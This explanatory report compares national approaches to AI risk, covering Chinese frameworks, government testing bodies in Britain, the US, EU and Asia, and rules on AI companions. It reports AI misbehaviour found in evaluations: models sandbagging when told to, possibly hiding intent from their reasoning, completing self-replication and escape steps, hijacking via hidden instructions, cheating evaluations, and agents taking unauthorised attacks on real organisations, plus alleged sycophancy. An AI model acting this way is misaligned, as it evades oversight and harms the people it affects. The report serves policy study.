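Among the students surveyed, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Only 17% agreed that it could threaten humanity's existence, while 64% disagreed. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI that acts against human intentions came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a similar poll, so this ranking does not show a difference between the two countries.

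Existential risk ranked much higher when the students compared only the dangers of AI. Surveillance or loss of privacy received the most first-choice votes (27%), followed by existential risk and then misinformation. When Corvino and Li also counted lower choices, misinformation moved up to second and existential risk fell to third. Wealth inequality, political tension and bias ranked lower by either method.

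A worried minority could explain why existential risk ranked so high when so few students believed in it. Surveillance took 27% of first choices, leaving 73% for at least six other dangers, an average of at most about 12% each. If most of the 17% who thought AI could threaten humanity put existential risk first, their votes alone could probably have lifted it to second place. A worried minority could also explain its fall to third, because other students would have ranked it lower.

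The students' order of concerns does not look especially hierarchist. Hierarchists should be relatively untroubled by state surveillance, yet surveillance came first. Some students may have been thinking of surveillance by companies, however. Fear of the authorities is unlikely to have inflated this answer, because anyone who felt watched would have had a reason to choose something else. The survey was anonymous, but students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment.

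The answers on regulation are harder to interpret. Among the students, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, but in a 2022 poll, 82% of Americans also wanted AI regulated in their own country. The clearest difference was over a six-month pause in developing large AI systems. Only 35% of the students supported it and 43% opposed it, while 51% to 61% of Americans had supported a pause in polls a year earlier.

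These students are among China's most privileged and probably know more about AI than most people, so their answers don't represent the Chinese public. They also answered before Framework 2.0 and Xi's speech. Still, their answers show that educated people in the same national culture can see the same danger very differently. The students mostly dismiss the threat of extinction, while Chinese researchers are testing models for scheming and self-replication.

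### Concern, diplomacy or party control?

Genuine concern best explains the scientists' behaviour. Some of them warned about catastrophic risks when doing so brought them little political advantage, and Chinese laboratories now publish unfavourable results about Chinese models.

Officials' views are harder to know. Sheehan and Singer give good reasons to believe TC260 wrote Framework 2.0 mainly for a Chinese audience. TC260 published it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations a week later, and version 1.0 had led to Chinese standards. Xi's January warning also came at a party meeting. But Sheehan and Singer conclude that China still gives development more weight than risk, and China requires developers to test for subversion but not for loss of control.

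Diplomacy explains many of the leaders' public statements. As early as 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to press a stop button. In his 2026 speech, addressed partly to foreign heads of government, Xi promised AI training for developing countries and promoted the new organisation in Shanghai. Lu argues that Chinese leaders have more reason to show that they share international concerns now that Chinese models are close to the best American ones.

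The English summary of the speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), is weak evidence against this reading. It includes the call for human control but omits the sentence about loss of control, which the ministry would probably have kept if Xi had intended it mainly for foreigners. However, the summary shortens much of the speech and leaves out the whole paragraph that contained the sentence, so the omission may be an accident of editing.

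The third possibility is that the party wants nothing to escape its control, including AI. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears, among other things, AI that escapes human control and therefore the party's. The day before Xi's speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay on AI. Arcesati infers from it that the party may be adopting a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that Framework 2.0 should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

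This reading would fit the hierarchist version of the fear, in which AI is a disobedient subordinate. In version 1.0, TC260 listed the danger of uncontrollable AI directly after the danger of AI challenging "traditional social order". Hierarchists could find both alarming for the same reason. The remedies also fit, since TC260 wants to grade systems by risk and keep the final decision with people.

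But engineers in any country might propose an off switch, and a ruling party could want one without a hierarchist culture behind it. What TC260 blames is slightly more informative. It mentions terrorists, criminals and sudden leaps in the technology, while egalitarians would be expected to blame the powerful companies that build AI. Its passage on labour is more egalitarian, because it attributes workers' weaker position partly to the growing importance of capital, but officials trained in Marxism would probably say the same.

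According to Lu, Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones, and took it more seriously as the gap closed. This shift is hard to explain by culture alone, because it happened within a few years and national values usually change much more slowly.

New rules could help distinguish between the three readings. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, expects more testing of models' abilities before release. If regulators required developers to test for scheming and self-replication, diplomacy alone would be a poor explanation, because a speech would have impressed foreigners at less cost to Chinese companies. Genuine concern and party control would both remain plausible. A model that reliably obeys its developer is under human control, but it is under the party's control only if the developer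 obeys the party. Rules that gave officials the "one-click" switch, even when a company could stop its own model, would therefore favour party control as the explanation.

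## What do government testing bodies outside China measure?

China makes companies test their own chatbots before release. Most other governments that test AI have instead set up small technical bodies that test advanced models directly, usually with the developers' cooperation. These bodies can start testing for a new danger within months because they don't have to define the harm precisely enough for a court. Their choice of tests is therefore fairly direct evidence of what their governments take seriously, although staff, money and official instructions also limit that choice.

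Some tests measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Others measure how easily someone can get a model to give help that its developer forbids. A few measure effects on people, such as whether talking with a chatbot changed their political opinions.

### New names in Britain and the United States

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and focused it more on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by a British trade association. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had worked on bias before, and its February 2024 demonstrations included one on biased career advice.

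Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recorded the announcement (NIST, 2025). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists its new duties, which include identifying AI abilities that could threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and studying international competition and the use of foreign AI.

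By October 2026 the body had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, as given on NIST's page for the center, now refers to "SI" instead of AI but lists the same three examples of dangerous abilities. The center must also look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

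The White House may soon have more say over the center's work. The administration plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the center.

A Labour government in Britain and a Republican one in the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The left-of-centre British government also moved its institute away from bias, which fits poorly with cultural theory, because the theory predicts that egalitarians care about discrimination more than most people do.

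### Britain

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone cause harm
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, including AI that acts without meaningful human oversight
- societal resilience, or what happens as people come to rely on AI widely
- human influence, including manipulation and deception

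Two more teams work on how to measure any AI system accurately. AISI prefers to work on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government is well placed to reduce. Those criteria favour catastrophes over everyday unfairness. AISI listed child sexual abuse material only as an emerging area it was exploring.

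One of the simpler tests measured whether models would help with crimes. AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for criminal help, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, and reworded them to make a larger set. They put these to several models, and a language model sorted each answer into substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. The test covered only text and single questions, and it did not measure whether the help would have been useful to a criminal.

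UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of tests on more than 30 models.

| Area | What AISI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Open-ended questions, compared with experts who had PhDs | The best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts |
| Cyberattack | Tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience | Success rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% |
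| Autonomy | Software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour | Success rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025 |
| Self-replication | Eleven simplified tasks | Success rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Expert time needed to get past them | 10 minutes for one model, over seven hours for another released six months later |
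| Political information | Beliefs after using a chatbot or an internet search | Almost no difference |
| Emotional use | A survey of 2,028 people in Britain | 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so daily |

The biology result is less dramatic than it sounds. The questions were so hard that the experts averaged only 38%, so a score 60% higher would be about 61%. AISI also tested whether models helped people with no scientific background write instructions for a laboratory procedure. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, and a workable plan could still fail in the laboratory.

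For loss of control, AISI tests abilities a model would need to escape. To copy itself across the internet, a model would have to obtain money, computing power and its own weights, then install itself on another machine and stay there. Models did best at the early steps, such as buying computing power, and struggled to install and maintain copies. They would also have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. AISI therefore considered real self-replication unlikely to succeed at the time, despite the 60% success rate.

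AISI has also tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. Models could do this when AISI told them to. The institute then used software to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had done it unprompted, and found none. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, so it could have missed a model that kept its intentions out of that text.

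AISI found at least one universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works for many forbidden requests. The increase in jailbreaking time from ten minutes to seven hours shows that developers can make models much harder to jailbreak, but they had concentrated on biological misuse, and other requests were often easier to get through. Across models, ability and resistance to attack were almost unrelated, so a developer can't count on a more capable model to be safer.

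The research on politics measured how models influence people. Larger models were more persuasive in conversations about political issues, and training a model specifically to persuade had an even bigger effect. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI's experiment on looking up political information had more reassuring results. Using a chatbot increased belief in accurate information, and reduced belief in misinformation, about as much as an ordinary internet search did. In a survey of almost 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election.

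Emotional dependence is the area that seems least related to national security. Besides the survey, AISI ran trials and studied an online community of people who use AI companions. During one outage, users posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described symptoms such as anxiety and disturbed sleep. People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached, so this doesn't show how common dependence is. AISI continued this research on social harms after it was renamed and became a security body.

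Some of these results are now well out of date. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists newer publications, including a May 2026 finding that models' abilities on long cyber tasks were growing faster than before. The tests for loss of control have also changed. In 2026 AISI published a benchmark for whether AI agents can break out of closed test environments, and a study of whether models would sabotage safety research. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The sabotage study and the supply-chain simulations measure whether models misbehave without being asked to, while the breakout benchmark, like the self-replication tasks, measures ability.

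AISI also lost control of AI agents during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, and they took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an examination of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued such an attack. The incident gives Britain an obvious reason to test for loss of control, but AISI had been doing so long before.

### The United States

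CAISI's best-known publications are evaluations of Chinese models, which President Trump directed it to carry out in his AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first, published in September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

The largest differences were in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

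CAISI also measured political content by having models answer, in their own words, 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to these politically sensitive questions as American models did. This was an increase from a low level, since DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

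In its next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a larger set of questions and reported a "CCP alignment score". For each question, it calculated the percentage of the party's talking points that the answer agreed with, then averaged these percentages. An answer that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with DeepSeek's earlier ones, because the questions had changed.

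The difference between languages is more informative than the score in any one language. A tester who used only English would have found a fairly open model and missed the much heavier censorship that someone using it in Chinese would encounter, even in Toronto or Kuala Lumpur. The cause could be deliberate training for the Chinese market or the large amount of official material in Chinese-language data, and the scores don't show which.

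CAISI treats the score as a measure of censorship, but repeating a talking point is different from censoring an answer by refusing a question, and a model can do either without the other. The test also measures agreement only with the Chinese Communist Party, so a model that consistently repeated the American government's talking points could still score zero. An Indian or Brazilian official choosing between an American model and a Chinese one would want to know how much each model agrees with both governments.

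This is nearly the reverse of the tests Chinese companies must run. An answer that follows Beijing's position on Taiwan helps a chatbot pass in China but raises its CCP alignment score in Washington. Americans are usually described as individualists, who might be expected to object to censorship, but officials also presented the DeepSeek results as a commercial victory. Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

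Three evaluations that followed in 2026 did not include the political measure. The first covered the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that the model was the most capable Chinese one it had tested, about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covered more kinds of failure. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a much better result than DeepSeek's the year before, although attacks tailored to the model by software were more successful. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved developing attacks on software when CAISI didn't say the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail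 but not for accuracy, so the scores don't show how much the answers would help an attacker.

AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated the third model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

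When they work separately, CAISI treats models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as foreign competitors, while AISI treats them as widely available tools. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In an analysis from the same month, AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found the open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

None of these evaluations measures whether a model would escape human control. Hijacking comes closest, but in hijacking the user loses control to another person. CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations, and its successor has drafted practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, according to NIST's list of updates. That work could lead to tests for loss of control, which is not among the current mandate's examples of "demonstrable risks".

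### The European Union

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It has outsourced much of its testing. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9,080,000 tender in six lots, five of them for particular risks. Four match the risks that signatories of the EU's code of practice must always assess: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth, "sociotechnical risks", is broader and could cover harms that the code's list omits.

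For each risk, contractors must hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a model of how the harm could happen, scenarios, and thresholds for concern. They then develop new tests, which will be private to the Commission, according to the tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*. Developers can't train a model to pass questions they have never seen, whereas Chinese companies write most of their own test questions. The secrecy also means that outsiders may never learn which failures the EU found.

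FAR.AI, an American nonprofit, leads the work on weapons. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will test how much AI could help people who want to cause harm with such weapons, and will brief the Commission regularly. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the tests on manipulation. One of its partners, SecureBio (2026), will develop the biological evaluations and had already won a contract from CAISI for similar work.

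If the EU and the US government buy biological tests from the same specialists, the tests may be similar even if Europeans and Americans fear different things. Shared software has a similar effect. CAISI used Inspect, a free testing program from AISI, for parts of its GLM-5.2 assessment. The EU's decision to pay for tests on five risks is better evidence of its priorities than the details of any one test will be.

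### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India

Singapore has paid more attention to culture. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit, ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to make a system fail. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, looked for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. Specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology helped decide what counted as bias in each country, since an outsider might not recognise an insulting stereotype about a Thai region or an Indian caste.

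Participants got biased answers by asking ordinary questions. About 69% of the biased answers they recorded were in regional languages and about 31% were in English. Gender stereotypes were the most common kind of bias, at roughly 26%. These shares depend partly on how often participants tried each language and subject, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to give a biased answer in Thai or Korean than in English.

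If Singapore is a hierarchist country, the exercise is some evidence against the idea that such countries care little about discrimination. A defender of cultural theory could reply that a multi-ethnic state may see ethnic insults as a threat to public order. The exercise can't rule that out, but it also covered gender and social class.

Japan's AI Safety Institute began with guidance. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, first published in September 2024, gives ten perspectives from which to assess a system built on a language model:

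- control of toxic output
- misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended uses
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

Toxic output includes information that would help with terrorism or crime. The guide suggests questions for assessors and recommends a mixture of technical tests, red-teaming and checks on how an organisation manages its system. It is not a test, so it has no scores. The list doesn't look especially hierarchist, because several of its items, such as data quality and explainability, are what an engineer would check in any complicated product.

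South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a government-funded electronics research institute. The science ministry asked it to address three broad concerns, which were the technical limits of AI, misuse by people, and loss of control. South Koreans were the least worried about AI in Pew's 25-country survey, so public anxiety probably isn't why loss of control is on that list. The institute's clearest contribution to published testing has been to test models in Korean during joint exercises with other countries.

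India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. The government's IndiaAI Mission has funded research through the institute and related programmes. One group of five projects, chosen from more than 400 proposals, covers deepfake detection, bias, and security testing of generative AI. One examines gender bias in language models that give farming advice, a use that American and British testers have had little reason to consider. These projects build tools, which must still be used on particular models before there are results to publish about how biased those models are.

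### What did they test together?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were nine countries and the European Commission. At the meeting, three of them presented the results of a first joint exercise, and members have run two more since.

| Results published | Failures tested | Who took part and what they did |
|---|---|---|
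| November 2024 | Errors in general knowledge, invented facts, weakness in some languages | The United States, Britain and Singapore tested one Meta model |
| June 2025 | Privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, copyright violations, jailbreaking | Singapore led; Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea took part |
| July 2025 | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks | Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain the work on cyberattacks, with the same members |

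The June 2025 exercise is the most useful for comparing cultures because nine members used the same list of five harms. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Members contributed technical help and their languages, with Japan working in Japanese, Kenya in Kiswahili and South Korea in Korean. A language model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked them.

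Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. The human checkers also disagreed with the automatic grader in ways that varied by language, so relying on the grader alone could have made its errors look like a difference between countries.

Japan and Kenya could use the same list even if neither considers those five harms the most important. Nearly every government objects to violent crime and leaked personal data, so an international group can agree on these harms more easily than on insults to religion or the state. The exercise does show that institutes from very different societies can define the same harms the same way and test for them.

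The EU AI Office was one of three network members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the July 2025 exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States stayed in the network but did not take part in either 2025 exercise. It has worked more closely with Britain alone, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024 and on Kimi K3 in 2026.

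The network has also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the new British and American names, it leaves out "safety". The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good testing practice. Governments can agree on parts of that practice, such as how many times to repeat a test, even if they disagree about which harms matter.

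### Which failures has each body tested?

In the table below, "tested" means that a body has published results, alone or with others. "Commissioned" means that it has hired or sought outsiders to develop tests or tools. "Named" means that it lists the harm as a concern. A dash means that none of these is evident from the body's main publications.

| Failure mode | Britain | United States | EU | Singapore | Japan | South Korea | India |
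|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Tested | Tested | Commissioned | – | Named | – | – |
| Cyberattack | Tested | Tested | Tested | – | – | – | – |
| Loss of control | Tested | – | Commissioned | – | – | Named | – |
| Bias | Tested in 2024 | – | – | Tested | Named | – | Commissioned |
| Language gaps | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | – |
| Political content | Tested (persuasion) | Tested (CCP narratives) | Commissioned (manipulation) | – | Named (disinformation) | – | – |
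| Emotional reliance | Tested (studies of users) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Child safety | Named | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The number of entries in a country's column reflects its testing budget at least as much as its fears. Britain has the most entries, but AISI describes itself as the largest government team of its kind in the world. A dash for South Korea or India may mean that a young institute has few staff, or that another ministry deals with the harm.

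Money alone doesn't explain why the kinds of test differ. Singapore had the resources to lead two international exercises and used them to examine language, privacy and fraud, while its own large exercise examined bias. CAISI had the resources to run 19 benchmarks on seven models and chose to include tests for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Tests of "political content" also measure quite different failures. Britain measures whether a chatbot changes voters' minds, while the United States measures whether a foreign chatbot repeats the views of its home country's government.

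Legal limits on testing, rather than indifference, help explain why the row for child safety is nearly empty. In many countries, creating sexual images of children is a crime, even by accident during a test, so a testing body can't simply ask a model for them and count how often it complies. AISI published its approach to such material in December 2025 and works on it with other parts of government and outside experts.

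## Are harm to children and emotional dependence a concern of particular cultures?

Government testing bodies have published very little about how chatbots affect children, but lawmakers and prosecutors have been much more active. Since 2025, China, Australia, Italy and several American states have adopted rules on the subject, and nine American states have sued OpenAI.

Countries can agree that something is harmful and still describe the harm differently. Suppose a fifteen-year-old spends every evening talking to a chatbot that plays a devoted girlfriend. One official may see an addict, another a suicide risk, a third a customer deceived by a company, and a fourth a child learning the wrong lessons about love. These descriptions lead to different laws. The first official might limit how long the child can chat, while the third might make the company change its advertising. Cultural theory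 can't predict which countries will worry about children, because hierarchists and egalitarians both have reasons to, but it might do better at predicting how a country will describe the harm.

### How many young people use AI companions?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or comfort. Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). In an 11-country study by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and most of them found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

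People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness in Gallup's survey. The researchers couldn't tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI makes people lonelier, or whether something else explains both.

Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain were the least interested in AI. Only about 20% used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. These figures cover every use of AI, so they are only a rough guide to how much young people use it for companionship. Still, they suggest that American officials are suing for some reason other than unusually frequent AI use among young Americans. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles who had one.

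### What does China require?

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* are its first rules specifically for AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Under Article 2, they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer the public continuous emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, and tools for study or research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

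Article 8 forbids companies from flattering users to the point that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Under Article 10, a company may not aim to replace users' social lives or control their minds. These rules protect adults as well as children. Article 18 requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and, when a user seems too dependent, a prominent notice that the replies come from AI. Under Article 19, users must be able to leave easily, without the chatbot trying to keep them talking.

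Minors get more protection under Article 14. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also provide a "minor mode" in which guardians can receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Companies must identify likely minors, switch them to this mode and provide a way to appeal.

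Article 12 requires companies to collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. When a user shows extreme emotion, Article 13 requires the chatbot to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the company must step in and promptly tell the guardian or emergency contact.

Article 8 also repeats political bans that apply to ordinary chatbots, and it lists "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the party's version. Companion chatbots, such as virtual girlfriends, must therefore avoid both making users dependent and casting doubt on the official history of the revolution.

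Companies must assess a service's safety before launching it, after major changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Articles 22 and 23 require them to report to the provincial internet regulator on matters such as training data, crisis response, users' ages, time spent on the service, and protection for minors and older people. Unlike the general chatbot standard, the measures don't specify a number of test questions or a pass mark. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that emotional dependence isn't a separate category in the assessment, although it is one of the main harms the measures are meant to prevent.

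A technical standard could fill this gap, and TC260 has already invited submissions for one. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a proposal by Hong Yanqing for recognising emotional interaction. A service would need to meet any two of three criteria: it actively detects emotions, it changes its replies based on what it detects, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. A tester could use these criteria to identify services that need regulation, but not to determine whether their users had become dependent.

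### What changed from the draft?

The CAC published a draft for public comment on 27 December 2025. The final text, as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, is stricter than the draft in some places and weaker in others.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final version, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuous emotional interaction, with exemptions |
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other services only under 14 |
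| Suicide risk | A human takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company offers help and makes the same contact |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and safety warnings |
| Training models on users' chats | Separate consent required | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Other training data | Must fit core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture | Must be lawful and fit core socialist values |
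| Political content | National security and honour, ethnic unity, illegal religion, rumours | Also subversion, separatism, historical nihilism and others |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Some of these changes probably made the rules easier for companies to follow. Singer and Sheehan had predicted that regulators would soften the rule on training, because most companies use conversations to improve their models. They also reported the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private.

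The fines in the final measures are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, and it applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health. But regulators can also order a company to stop offering a service. Just Security reports that ByteDance and Alibaba shut down user-created characters on Doubao and Qwen, which have about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, around the day the measures took effect. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, and some parents were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang, where only four characters remained in minor mode, all tutors or homework helpers.

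Chinese legal scholars have also criticised the final text. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the text's definitions imprecise and its way of identifying vulnerable people too crude. Under the current categories, a healthy 70-year-old gets special protection but a severely depressed 30-year-old doesn't, at least until a crisis. Dong and Wang want regulators to consider users' mental condition.

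### How do American states treat the same harms?

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) compares both with China's draft. Both states require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. New York's law also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. In California, companies must give minors such a reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, and protect them from sexually explicit material. Companies there need to tell adults that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person could be misled.

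New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations of these duties, so two days of violations could cost more than most Chinese fines. In California, injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security, they address suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and protect minors from some manipulative techniques, such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot pretends to feel abandoned. No American statute gives adults the kind of general protection against dependence that China does.

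State attorneys general have also used older consumer-protection laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports that Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI from describing ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent.

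On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust and use it more. They also say that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misleads consumers about its safety. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections. The cases are pending, and the allegations are unproven.

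Some of the states' demands go far beyond child safety. They would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. This is a demand about loss of control in a lawsuit about deceived consumers, so the law under which a state sues doesn't reveal every harm that concerns its officials.

Unlike bias in AI, harm to children doesn't clearly divide Republicans and Democrats. Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI over alleged harm to teens are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York and California, whose attorneys general are Democrats, are leading a separate investigation into the company's effects on children and other vulnerable users. Earlier, 44 attorneys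 general from both parties warned AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*.

### Australia, Italy and the European Union

In September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered enforceable industry codes that cover AI companions. The codes took effect in March 2026 and require companies to protect minors from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. They mainly address harmful content, whereas China's Article 8 would also apply to a chatbot that was too hard to leave, even if it was never crude or dangerous.

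Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, partly because of risks to minors, and announced a €5 million fine in May 2025. Italy then passed a general AI law, Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, which requires children under 14 to have parental consent to use AI. China chose the same age for human-like services, although the two countries have very different political systems.

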